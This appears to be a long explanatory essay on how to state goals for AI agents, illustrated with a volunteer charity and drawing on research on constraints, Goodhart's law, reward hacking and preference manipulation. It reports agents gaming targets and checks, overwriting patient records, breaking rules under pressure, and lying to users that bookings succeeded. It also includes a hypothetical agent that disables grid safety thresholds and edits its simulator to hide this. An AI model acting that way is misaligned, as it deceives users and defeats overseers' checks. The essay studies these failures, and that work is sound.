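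In a related test with a net income target, the researchers closed an accounting loophole by revaluing stock at the end of the run. Inflated trades between the two GPT-6 Astra agents then occurred in one run out of three, down from all three. But the agents began to influence the market price used in the revaluation by selling their better coffee to each other, at the highest price the rule accepted, instead of to shops. Three runs per condition are too few to establish how often any of this happens. In both tests, though, the added rule stopped most or all of the trades it was aimed at, and the agents pursued the target in another way, which the rule didn't cover.

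An agent could also infer constraints from how people already behave, including limits that staff follow but never state. If the coordinator never rings volunteers after nine in the evening, even when a late call would fill a gap, there is probably a rule behind it. This method helps less with actions that nobody at the charity has had the chance to take. The coordinator has never sent 400 personalised messages in a minute, so the agent can't tell from the records whether they would object.

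### Sixty complaints in one week

A limit of 60 expected complaints over twelve weeks allows five complaints a week. It also allows eleven weeks with no complaints and one week with 60. Because the limit applies to the expected total, it even allows a plan with a 90% chance of no complaints and a 10% chance of 50 complaints every week, since 0.1 × 12 × 50 = 60.

| Plan | Expected total | Worst possible week | Average total in the worst tenth of cases |
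|---|---|---|---|
| Five complaints every week | 60 | 5 | 60 |
| Eleven quiet weeks, then 60 complaints | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| A 10% chance of 50 complaints every week | 60 | 50 | 600 |

Discounting makes this worse, because the usual formulation discounts costs as well as rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9 per week, 60 complaints in the final week count as about 17, while five complaints every week count as about 32.

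The last column of the table is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the expected loss in the worst cases. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) recommends limiting it when rare events matter, for example to stop a shop running badly short of stock during a surge in demand. A CVaR limit of 100 would rule out the gamble in the last row. It would still allow the plan with the single terrible week, because that plan's total is 60 in every case.

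A limit on each week would rule that plan out. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) distinguishes limits over a whole episode, which suit quantities such as energy use, from limits at every step, which it describes as indispensable for avoiding accidents. But its limit for each step still applies to the expected cost, so a 1% chance of 500 complaints this week counts as 5 complaints.

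Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, also remove the averaging over chance by requiring total damage to stay within a budget with probability 1. In their simplest example, one action brings a unit of reward and a unit of damage, and the other ends the episode. With a strict budget of 5, the best policy takes the harmful action five times and stops. With an average limit of 5, the best policy that doesn't depend on history takes the harmful action with probability 5/6 each time. Its damage averages 5 but exceeds 5 in about a third of episodes. To stay within the strict budget, the agent has to track how much it has used, so an agent that loses track of earlier complaints can't stay within it.

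Castellano and colleagues also argue that hard limits make safe policies easier to find, because the agent only has to learn whether an action can cause damage, not how often. The number of trials this takes doesn't depend on the length of the task, but it rises as the damage becomes rarer. The agent learns about damage by causing it, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a warehouse.

Sometimes no policy can meet a strict limit, since a volunteer may complain whatever the agent does. Ganai and colleagues therefore have their agent estimate the probability of a future violation. If the agent can avoid violations entirely, it maximises reward while doing so. Otherwise, it keeps the accumulated violations as low as possible and tries to return to a safe situation. An agent at the charity would need something similar, because a rule of "no injuries" gives it no guidance after the first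 injury.

### When the project changes

Whoever writes the limit has to guess which changes are coming. By week eight the charity may have twice as many volunteers, and five complaints from 100 people mean something different from five complaints from 50. Stating the limit as a rate, such as complaints per hundred shifts, would allow for growth, but not for the students' exams in May or a new feedback form that encourages people to report complaints they used to keep to themselves.

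Zuo and He let thresholds change over time. Their estimate uses only the most recent share of past episodes, so it can follow gradual shifts from one episode to the next. Within a single project, an agent that estimated the limit from recent weeks could make a serious mistake. If the staff put up with extra complaints during a busy month, the agent might treat this as permission to cause as many from then on.

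### Do agents obey stated constraints?

In a constrained MDP, the training algorithm enforces the limits, though Castellano and colleagues note that common methods guarantee this only in the long run and may break the limits many times first. A language-model agent usually gets its constraints as sentences in a prompt, alongside a target, and it may ignore them. Adding rules doesn't help if the agent breaks the ones it already has, and even an agent that follows every rule can cause harms that nobody listed.

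*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents obeyed rules in 40 simulated workplaces. Each agent had a role with ethical, legal or safety rules, a multi-step task, and a performance target. In one scenario, an agent had to recruit patients for a clinical trial and invite only those who met the medical criteria. The target was 50 invitations, but only 30 patients qualified. Another 25 had a test result of 10.5, just over the cut-off of 10.0. MiniMax-M2.7 called those results likely data entry errors, without evidence, and overwrote all 25.

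Every scenario came in two versions. The mandated version told the agent to ensure the outcome, and the incentivised version only made clear that the outcome was desirable. The twelve models, from 2025 and early 2026, deliberately broke constraints in between 0% and 62.8% of runs. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | Violations, incentivised | Violations, mandated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
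| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27.5% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.4% | 69.2% |

Most models broke the rules in more than a quarter of runs even in the incentivised version. Conflicting instructions are a much weaker excuse there than in the mandated version, where the agent could not honestly deliver what the user demanded. Ignorance doesn't explain much of the rule-breaking either. When Li and colleagues asked Grok 4.20 to judge its own violations separately, it rated 94% of them unethical.

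The results also depended heavily on the setting. Agents did nearly the same analysis of experimental data in two settings, but broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal article and 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal. Other language models judged the runs, with no human check. Li and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test that can't estimate how often violations happen in real use.

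In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) compared the same agents under low and high pressure. They added strict rules to existing tests of travel planning, web browsing and tool use, plus a medical scenario, and wrote requests that conflicted with the rules. In one task, the user urgently had to reach Tokyo by 9 a.m., but a rule prohibited flying and the fastest train would arrive five hours late. For tasks that were impossible within the rules, the right response was to refuse and explain why.

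Under high pressure, the share of constraint checks that GPT-4o passed fell from 71% to 55%, while its success rate rose from 61% to 69%. Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents trade safety for success, but their results only partly support this, because three of the five models they tested without extra safeguards became both less compliant and less successful. Asking GPT-4o to review its own plan for violations didn't help. Keeping signs of urgency out of the planning step reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop in compliance from 22 percentage points to 13. These models are old, and the pressure came from text in a simulation, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

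Li and colleagues recommend training agents to treat constraints as limits on which plans they may consider, rather than as penalties to weigh against the target. At the charity, an agent that treated its rules as penalties would break one whenever doing so filled enough shifts.

### A few rules that are easy to check

The best case for constraints may be a modest one, in which the charity gives up on listing every harm and writes a few bright-line rules, which leave little room for interpretation:

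- Send no messages to volunteers between 9 p.m. and 8 a.m.
- Remove nobody from the rota without the coordinator's approval.
- Keep a copy of the old rota that staff can restore.

Anyone can check the first two rules against the agent's records and test the third by restoring the rota. Nobody has to predict how many volunteers will remain in week 30 or agree on what "fair" means. If the agent breaks a rule, staff can find out the same day, whereas a flaw in a full objective might take months to notice. Rules about actions also prevent good behavior from offsetting bad, so ten quiet nights don't make up for a message at 3 a.m.

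Such rules still need checks that are hard to fool. In some of Li and colleagues' scenarios, the checking script confirmed only that a safety log existed, so an agent could pass by creating an empty one. A charity that asked for "the coordinator's approval" would want to check that the approval came from the coordinator's own account.

The rules also don't specify what the agent should achieve. An agent that did nothing for twelve weeks would satisfy all three, and the staff would still have to decide what they meant by "improve".

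## What happens when a fixed score stands for success?

The charity's staff could define "improve" with a number, such as the share of shifts filled each week. The agent could read it off the rota, and in week twelve everyone would know whether it had gone up. A number that stands in for the intended goal is called a proxy. The share of shifts filled is a sensible proxy because a charity that treats its volunteers well usually fills its shifts. But an agent trying hard to raise the number can also do so by ringing the same ten obliging people until they give up.

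### Goodhart's law

This problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. It is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Part of the gap between a plan's score and its real benefit comes from picking the plan with the top score. Suppose the agent predicts a score for each of many plans, and each score is the plan's real benefit plus an error, perhaps from a quirk in how the charity counts shifts. If benefits and errors both follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 10 points, then on average half of the top score is error. The best of 10 plans scores about 22 and delivers 11, while the best of 1,000 scores about 46 and delivers 23, so searching more plans alone roughly doubles the gap.

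This would disappoint the charity but not harm it, since the real benefit also rose. Harm comes when the agent can raise the score only by making something worse that the score leaves out. Early on, it may fill shifts by reminding people who had forgotten, which causes little trouble for anyone. Once it has used up the easy improvements, it has to put more pressure on volunteers or make more work for the coordinator.

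### A score that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model that trade-off mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A person wants as much as possible of each of L attributes of the world, but every attribute uses up a limited resource, so they can't all be high at once. A robot acts for the person, but its score covers only J of those attributes (J < L). The robot gradually changes the world until its score approaches the highest possible value, and the person can't predict its route.

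Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder and more costly, and wellbeing is extremely difficult. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the score. The total value is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, so each extra unit of an attribute uses up more of that limit than the one before.

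The same formulas apply to the charity. Suppose the attributes are sign-ups, retention, staff time saved and fairness, none of which can go below zero, and the score is sign-ups plus retention.

| Point in the work | Sign-ups | Retention | Staff time saved | Fairness | Score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Best for the charity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
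| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest possible score | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, total value rises with the score because the charity had neglected sign-ups and retention. After that, total value falls while the score keeps rising. The last step adds 0.14 to the score and takes 2 points from the attributes the score omits. In the recommender example, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that the robot eventually destroyed value whichever two attributes they put in the score.

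If the robot's work settles into a final state, every attribute the score omits is provably at its minimum there. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resource on an attribute the score includes, and raise its score.

In the table, the damage stops at 14.14 because fairness can't go below zero. Their main theorem covers cases where an omitted attribute can fall much further. For any level of value, however low, the robot ends up below it if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every optimisation algorithm and every incomplete choice of attributes, provided, roughly, that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or bad. Diminishing returns are a typical reason for this, since each further sign-up tends to matter less to the charity or cost it more.

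The theorem describes where the process ends, but the charity's agent may well stop after twelve weeks, while the total is still rising. The model also assumes that attributes always compete. At a real charity, more people might stay if shifts were fairer. An agent that optimized only for retention would then improve fairness too, but only as far as it helped retention.

### Changing the score during the work

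Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also studied a version in which the person checks on the robot at regular intervals and can keep the score, replace it or switch the robot off. At each check, the score should cover the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the value gained per unit of resource used. With the formulas above, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s).

At the start, sensitivity is 1/6 for sign-ups and retention and 1/12 for the other two attributes, so the staff have put the right pair in the score. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the staff should stop the agent. If they let it continue to the third row, sensitivity is 1/2 for fairness and 1/14 for sign-ups, so the score then covers the wrong pair.

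Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that each round of this process improves matters if the robot is efficient, changes the world little before the next check, and leaves the person able to change the score. An efficient robot reduces an attribute the score omits only as much as it must to raise one the score includes. An inefficient robot could do enormous damage for a tiny gain between two checks, so the only guaranteed protection is to switch it off immediately.

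A robot that kept every attribute the score omits unchanged would be safe even with a fixed score, because any gain in the score would be a real gain. Combining this with regular updates to the score can reach the best possible state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that holding a large set of unlisted attributes constant is hard.

Updating the score is easier for the staff than writing a complete reward function, since they only have to know what matters most at the moment. But the person in the model can see the whole state, including everything the score omits, and the staff may not. If volunteers strain their backs and say nothing, the staff will renew the same score every week without knowing they should change it.

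### A score that rewards the means

A score can also fail by rewarding a step toward the goal, even if it leaves nothing out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can stay at an instrumental goal, useful only for what it leads to, or move on to a terminal goal, which people want for its own sake. The terminal goal brings a large reward, but the agent then spends a long time in an ordinary state. If the score gives even a small reward for the instrumental goal, the agent can get a higher average reward by staying there.

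Suppose the charity's agent earns 1 point for each week with a planning meeting and 20 points for each better rota it introduces, which takes 30 weeks without meetings. Working on rotas therefore earns an average of 0.67 points a week, while holding meetings earns 1. An agent that maximises its average would hold meetings for ever, even though the staff valued a new rota at 20 times as much as a week with a meeting.

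### How much would a safe score have to specify?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about its designer's wishes a score must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. They study consequentialist objectives, which score the outcome and ignore how the agent reached it. They call a rule deontological if it judges the action itself, as a rule against messaging volunteers at night does.

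They define a catastrophe by comparing two imaginary agents. The first acts without any information about its environment or its designer's wishes. Their example is a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. They call the best expected result from such an agent the contemporary value. The second agent is extremely capable but maximises an arbitrary score unrelated to what anyone wants. They expect it to do far more harm, because it would rearrange the world to suit the score, and they call its expected result the primordial value. A catastrophe is a result below some threshold between the two values.

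Their main theorem states that if a capable agent's expected result stays at or above the threshold, then

I ≥ (1/p) × D

where I is the information, in bits, that the score contains about the designer's wishes. For any particular outcome, there is some chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face, and p is the highest such chance. D measures how far the threshold lies above what an arbitrary score would achieve:

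D = V log₂(V/W) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − W))

Here V is the threshold and W is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. The bound divides by p because the agent may be unable to reach a given acceptable outcome, so the score has to identify roughly 1/p acceptable outcomes to provide fallbacks.

With V at 0.5 and W at 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the score needs at least 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes, which would fit on a memory stick. Marklund and colleagues consider much larger numbers. In their main example, an outcome is the full record of everything a coding agent will observe, which might take terabytes to specify, and the agent might need millions or billions of fallbacks. Whether a safe score is feasible therefore depends on how rare and how unattainable acceptable outcomes are, and nobody has measured either.

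The theorem also relies on strong assumptions:

- The designer fixes the score before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent then knows the environment fully and finds the policy with the highest expected score.
- Knowing how good one outcome is gives no information about how good any other is, or about which ones the agent can reach.

The last of these describes people poorly. A coordinator who dislikes one rota with three early starts in a row will dislike most others like it. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which the agent can generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes and p is the chance of reaching a group. They argue that p would still be tiny, assuming that outcomes in the same group are attainable in the same environments. But if a capable agent could nearly always reach some broad group, such as "the charity carries on much as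 before", p would be close to 1 and the bound in the example would drop to about 4 bits.

Current agents don't fit the assumption of perfect maximisation either. The paper's abstract applies the results to any objective from modern industrial AI development, but its conclusion is more qualified. Companies often stop training early and then freeze the model, so an agent in use is not explicitly optimising such an objective. Some researchers worry that it may behave as if it were.

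Marklund and colleagues also accept that most known cases of reward hacking, in which an agent scores well while defeating the intended goal, have been benign, and that designers can usually patch the score. But they worry that nobody can list every failure in advance. They imagine a coding agent that works on an electricity grid and is scored on power cuts and simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes.

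The same paper has a result about weaker optimisation that is more practical for the charity. As long as some uninformed policies turn out better than others, some combination of score and level of optimisation will beat the contemporary value, however little information the designer can supply. Developers already limit optimisation by keeping a model's behaviour close to an earlier version's and by stopping training early, but both methods also limit how much good the agent can do.

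### Code that passes its tests

Software is a good place to measure how far a score departs from usefulness, because it has both automatic tests and people who decide whether to accept the work. In open-source projects, contributors submit changes as pull requests, and maintainers decide whether to merge them. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 reported problems from 12 such projects and uses tests to score an agent's solutions.

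In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared tests with human review on 18 tasks from two large projects. Maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of runs. METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests by hand and found none ready to merge. Four had passed the maintainers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and one had a fault in its core function. METR estimated, very roughly, that fixing a passing solution would take 26 minutes, a third of the time a maintainer took to do the whole task. The sample was small, and both projects have high standards that a less mature project might not need.

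For a larger study in March 2026, METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treated 68% as the maximum, so it adjusted a model's acceptance rate of 34% to 50%. On average, the automatic score was 24.2 percentage points higher than the adjusted acceptance rate and 34.9 points higher than the unadjusted rate.

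About half of the AI solutions that passed the tests would not have been good enough to merge, even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency. The only faults in some were untidy code or ignoring the project's conventions, but others broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem.

METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of better work, because each had one attempt and couldn't revise it after feedback, as human developers usually can. METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the remaining problems. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, so the gap may be different now. There is also weak evidence that merge rates rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year. When METR kept only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

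METR recommends treating benchmarks as one piece of evidence about how useful an agent is. The charity could treat the number of filled shifts the same way and discuss it each week alongside what the volunteers and the coordinator report.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software developers screen out faulty tasks from an older benchmark. It stopped using the benchmark in 2026, partly because some task statements had several valid readings but the tests accepted only one. An agent could interpret such a task sensibly, write working code and still fail. Another reason was that the tasks and their solutions are public, so models may have seen them in training. METR's maintainers found little sign of wrongly rejected work in a small check on three projects. They reviewed solutions to 27 problems that had failed the tests, and would have accepted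 a failed solution to only one of the problems.

### Checkable work and the rest

Despite these faults, checkable scores have driven much of the recent progress in AI. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and in mathematics and programming a computer can easily produce millions of them. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gives the standard explanation that this kind of training favours tasks where good and bad outputs are easy to tell apart. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, areas that AI companies had deliberately targeted. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check.

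In METR's original results, time horizons doubled every four months. Kinniment and colleagues then added longer, more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Models are further behind on work that calls for judgement, but they are improving. In one of METR's tests, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The article gives more prominence to the finding that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Both findings can be true if a design can meet a minimum standard without being worth using, but the second doesn't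 show the improvement over the year. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Newsroom America also reports that OpenAI's models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to do and to check. Because the two sets differ in both ways, the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the lack of a clear score.

Researchers disagree about whether the gap will last. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a common argument that it will. On this view, no AI judge or simulated research project can replace waiting to see whether a research idea was good, which can take years. In 2025, METR raised the possibility that AI judges could provide useful training signals for messier work, which would make the gap less likely to be a fundamental barrier. However, agents can also learn to exploit a judge's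 written criteria. Evidence may stay limited for a while, because measuring progress on such work requires the same hard-to-check judgements. METR's Matt Putz expects trends in this kind of work to remain difficult to establish.

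## What changes when people take part throughout?

A fixed score contains only the information that somebody put into it at the start, but staff at the charity can add more every day. In week three, for example, the coordinator can point out that the draft rota gives Amina the early start for the third week running, which the share of filled shifts doesn't measure. The bound that Marklund and colleagues proved assumes that the designer fixes the score before the agent learns about its environment, and that assumption no longer holds when staff keep commenting.

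But involving people also makes the objective less stable. They describe the same goal differently to different partners, the agent's work can change what they want, and they misjudge some kinds of work in consistent ways.

### One project, two descriptions

In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 engineers, researchers and designers to describe the same project twice, once for a human colleague and once for an AI. All of them already gave AI long tasks. Each chose a project that would take a few months, such as designing a script-writing assistant, and had 20 minutes for each description.

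The descriptions written for the AI averaged 346 words, compared with 175 for those written for a colleague. Colleagues got the purpose of the project, some possible directions and room to choose between them, which the researchers call a compass. The AI got railway tracks, in the form of output templates, lists of approved sources and rules about when to stop and report. One designer reused the colleague's text for the AI but added a demand for daily reports. The designer also gave the AI permission to "explore as broadly and as widely as you see fit", which nobody thought a colleague needed.

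Participants wrote this way because they expected an AI to follow instructions literally and miss their purpose. One engineer worried that an AI told to "use a database" would choose a sophisticated one that was very hard to maintain, while a colleague would realise that the project needed something simple.

The longer description therefore doesn't necessarily describe the goal more fully. Many of the extra words reflect the writer's opinion of AI. The coordinator might tell a new colleague to "make sure people feel expected", but tell the agent to send a reminder 48 hours before each shift. The agent can't work out from the second instruction that a nervous newcomer would prefer a phone call, and if it treats the reminder as the goal, it is again pursuing a proxy.

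All 16 participants worked at the researchers' own institution, and no AI carried out the projects, so the study doesn't show whether the tracks improve the work. Participants had models such as Claude 3.7 and GPT-5 in mind, and people may trust newer models with more freedom. Participants didn't simply want to treat the AI like a colleague. Their ideal AI would question the request before starting but wouldn't need motivating.

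### Can non-experts write rewards?

People may also find some forms of objective easier to write than others. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) compared two forms. A goal was a list of facts that should be true at the end. A reward was a table of points for taking certain actions while certain facts were true, such as 50 points for ending the task while the robot is holding the suitcase. Fifteen participants, most of whom had never taken an AI course, watched videos of three simple tasks, including a robot moving a suitcase, and tried to write a goal and a reward that would produce what they saw.

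47% of the rewards were correct but only 18% of the goals were, although the researchers had expected goals to be easier. The most common mistake was listing facts that were true only partway through, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it later put down. These participants described the procedure instead of the result they were asked for, which a reward can accommodate by giving points along the way. In a follow-up with five people, the videos highlighted facts that stopped being true, and 73% of the goals and 67% of the rewards were correct. In another version, both figures were 67%.

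The scoring in the first test slightly favoured rewards. A reward counted as correct even if it also allowed other behaviour, whereas an incomplete list of goals counted as wrong. Without those lenient cases, the figure for rewards drops to 38%, still twice the figure for goals. A separate group of 15 predicted behaviour almost equally well from goals (93%) and rewards (91%).

Non-experts therefore seem able to write rewards about as well as goals, but rewards took them longer (an average of 149 seconds, against 82 for goals), and 87% of participants found goals easier. However, the tasks were tiny, with six or seven facts and no chance events. Most importantly, the video showed participants exactly what they were supposed to want, and nobody can show the charity's staff a video of well-handled volunteers.

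### When the work changes the wishes

So far, we have assumed that the intended goal stays the same while the agent works towards it. Assistance games, in which the AI has to learn a person's reward function, usually assume this too. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a model called a dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP).

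An ordinary MDP has one reward function. A DR-MDP has one for each state of mind θ that the person could be in, where θ includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates the agent's actions. The transition probabilities take the form

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

which is the probability that action a moves the world from state s to s′ and the person from state of mind θ to θ′. The agent's actions can therefore change the judge as well as the work. Because each state of mind can score the same step differently, somebody has to decide which one counts. With H steps numbered from 0, three natural choices are

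- initial wishes: add up R(step t) as judged by θ₀;
- final wishes: add up R(step t) as judged by θ_H;
- moment-by-moment wishes: add up R(step t) as judged by θₜ.

Suppose the staff at first care most about personal contact with volunteers. Under a steady plan, the agent gives the coordinator a daily list of volunteers to ring, and the staff's wishes stay the same. Under a persuasive plan, the agent replaces the calls with automatic messages and sends staff a report every Monday showing how many volunteers replied. The figures are accurate, but the agent leaves out the regulars who have stopped coming. Eventually the staff care more about quick replies than about personal contact.

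The steady plan scores an average of 6 a week by the staff's original wishes. The persuasive plan scores 3 by those wishes and 9 by the wishes it produces. Over twelve weeks, the averages are:

| Wishes that judge the work | Steady plan | Persuasive plan | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 6 | 3 | Steady |
| Final | 6 | 9 | Persuasive |
| Moment by moment, if wishes change after week 3 | 6 | 7.5 | Persuasive |
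| Moment by moment, if wishes change after week 8 | 6 | 5 | Steady |

Judging the agent by the staff's final wishes gives it the strongest incentive to influence them, because their earlier objections are ignored. The agent gains from any change that makes the staff easier to please. Carroll and colleagues note that the standard way of training language models on human ratings resembles this objective, since people judge a response after reading it.

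If the agent is scored by what the staff want at each moment, influencing them lowers its score while they still object and raises it once they stop. If their wishes change after week 8, the persuasive plan's total score is behind at week 12, catches up at week 16 and stays ahead after that. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple cases in which one irreversible change of mind is possible. Given a long enough horizon, the agent will cause the change if the best long-run average score after it is higher than any the agent could achieve without it. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective.

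Judging the agent by the staff's initial wishes favours the steady plan, but it ignores anything the staff learn later, and the agent may gain by steering them back to their old views. An agent judged this way may also gain by pushing people into choices that make them unhappy. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that serves his initial wishes would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

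Comparing 9 with 6 also assumes that a point is worth the same before and after the staff's preferences change. The preferences alone can't justify this, because they don't determine the scale of the reward. If a point after the change is worth only half a point before it, the persuasive plan's 9 becomes 4.5 and the steady plan wins under every rule in the table.

A shorter horizon discourages slow persuasion, just as short episodes discourage other long-range plans, but it also keeps the system from accounting for later damage. For example, clickbait gets a click now but erodes readers' trust in a website over the following months, so a system that optimizes only for the next step will choose it.

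Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. One scores plans by the wishes people would have had without the agent, and another prohibits any departure from those wishes. The most cautious, ParetoUD, accepts a plan only if the person would rate it at least as highly as having no agent, in every state of mind they could reach. Suppose doing nothing scores 4 by both the old and the new wishes, and the steady plan scores 2 by the new ones. The persuasive plan then fails by the old wishes and the steady plan fails by the new ones, so the agent has to do nothing. Every objective they examined either could reward unwanted influence or was too cautious to be practical.

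### Models trained on approval

An incentive that exists in theory doesn't prove that training will teach a model to act on it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing the error. Because users disliked hearing about errors, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

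In therapy-style conversations, a model learned to encourage drug use and violence when users rated such responses highly. This happened even when only 2% of users did so. The model learned to recognise these users from details of their background and behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

The remedies only partly worked. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

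These experiments show what training on exploitable ratings can produce, but they don't measure how often such behaviour occurs in commercial systems. The users were simulated and the models are now old, though larger models from another family behaved similarly. The results also don't confirm the prediction about long horizons. When Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten steps, harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly, a result they attribute to unstable training.

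Evidence from real users suggests something similar. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the conversations could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users sent personal messages the AI had written and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The ratings don't show that training caused any of this, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some people may want to defer to the AI.

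People's behaviour can also change while their ratings barely change. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports an experiment in which personalising an AI changed how participants made decisions with it. The researchers detected almost no change in how participants evaluated the AI, except that people whose AI drew on their personal context said they felt more influenced. Asking the charity's staff whether the agent had changed their minds might therefore reveal more than asking whether they were satisfied with it.

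### Errors that reviewers miss

Even if the agent didn't change what the staff wanted, they could still approve bad work. Bowkis and colleagues make this argument about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Training on reviewers' approval removes only the errors they notice, so the remaining errors are concentrated where review is weakest.

Suppose a batch of the agent's rotas contains 20 faults. The coordinator would notice ten of them, such as double bookings, but would miss the other ten, such as giving the heavy lifting to people who never complain. If training removes nine of the visible faults, the coordinator sees one fault instead of ten, but 11 of the original 20 remain. If hidden faults also make a rota look tidier, training will produce more of them.

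Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons to expect AI errors to be hard to spot. Some won't resemble human mistakes, so reviewers won't know where to look. For example, a research agent might put the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents with the same weights and training data may also make the same mistake, so ten reports that agree could provide little more evidence than one.

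There is already evidence that agents misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Reviewers can still catch many such errors fairly easily, and it is only a prediction that they will miss more as the work gets harder.

The argument is about AI safety research, where one mistaken approval could release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error. In other fields, later results often correct bad judgement, as when experiments led physicists to give up the idea that light travels through an invisible "aether". The charity has some of this protection, because a double booking causes trouble within days. But staff may never learn about a strained back if nobody reports it, so the argument applies fully to faults like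 that.

### Approval now, benefit later

People can also know exactly what they like today and still be wrong about what will help them. The position paper *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies should offer at least one optional mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being rather than their approval of the next reply.

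One example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once. Repeated for weeks, it can keep the user from facing the situation honestly, but rating each reply separately can't penalise that pattern. One suggestion is to ask users about regret and progress days or weeks later. In the proposed mode, users would also choose whether the AI carries out requests, thinks them through with the user, or challenges the user as a coach would. The AI would have to give reasons for disagreeing, and the user could overrule it.

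One objection is that the mode is paternalistic, because somebody has to decide what counts as well-being. Anderson and colleagues reply that it would be voluntary, reversible and open about its aims, though they concede that defaults and labels can still steer people. They also consider the objection that follow-up surveys are noisy and intrusive. They answer that companies already optimise for measures such as engagement, which also shape people's lives and get less scrutiny.

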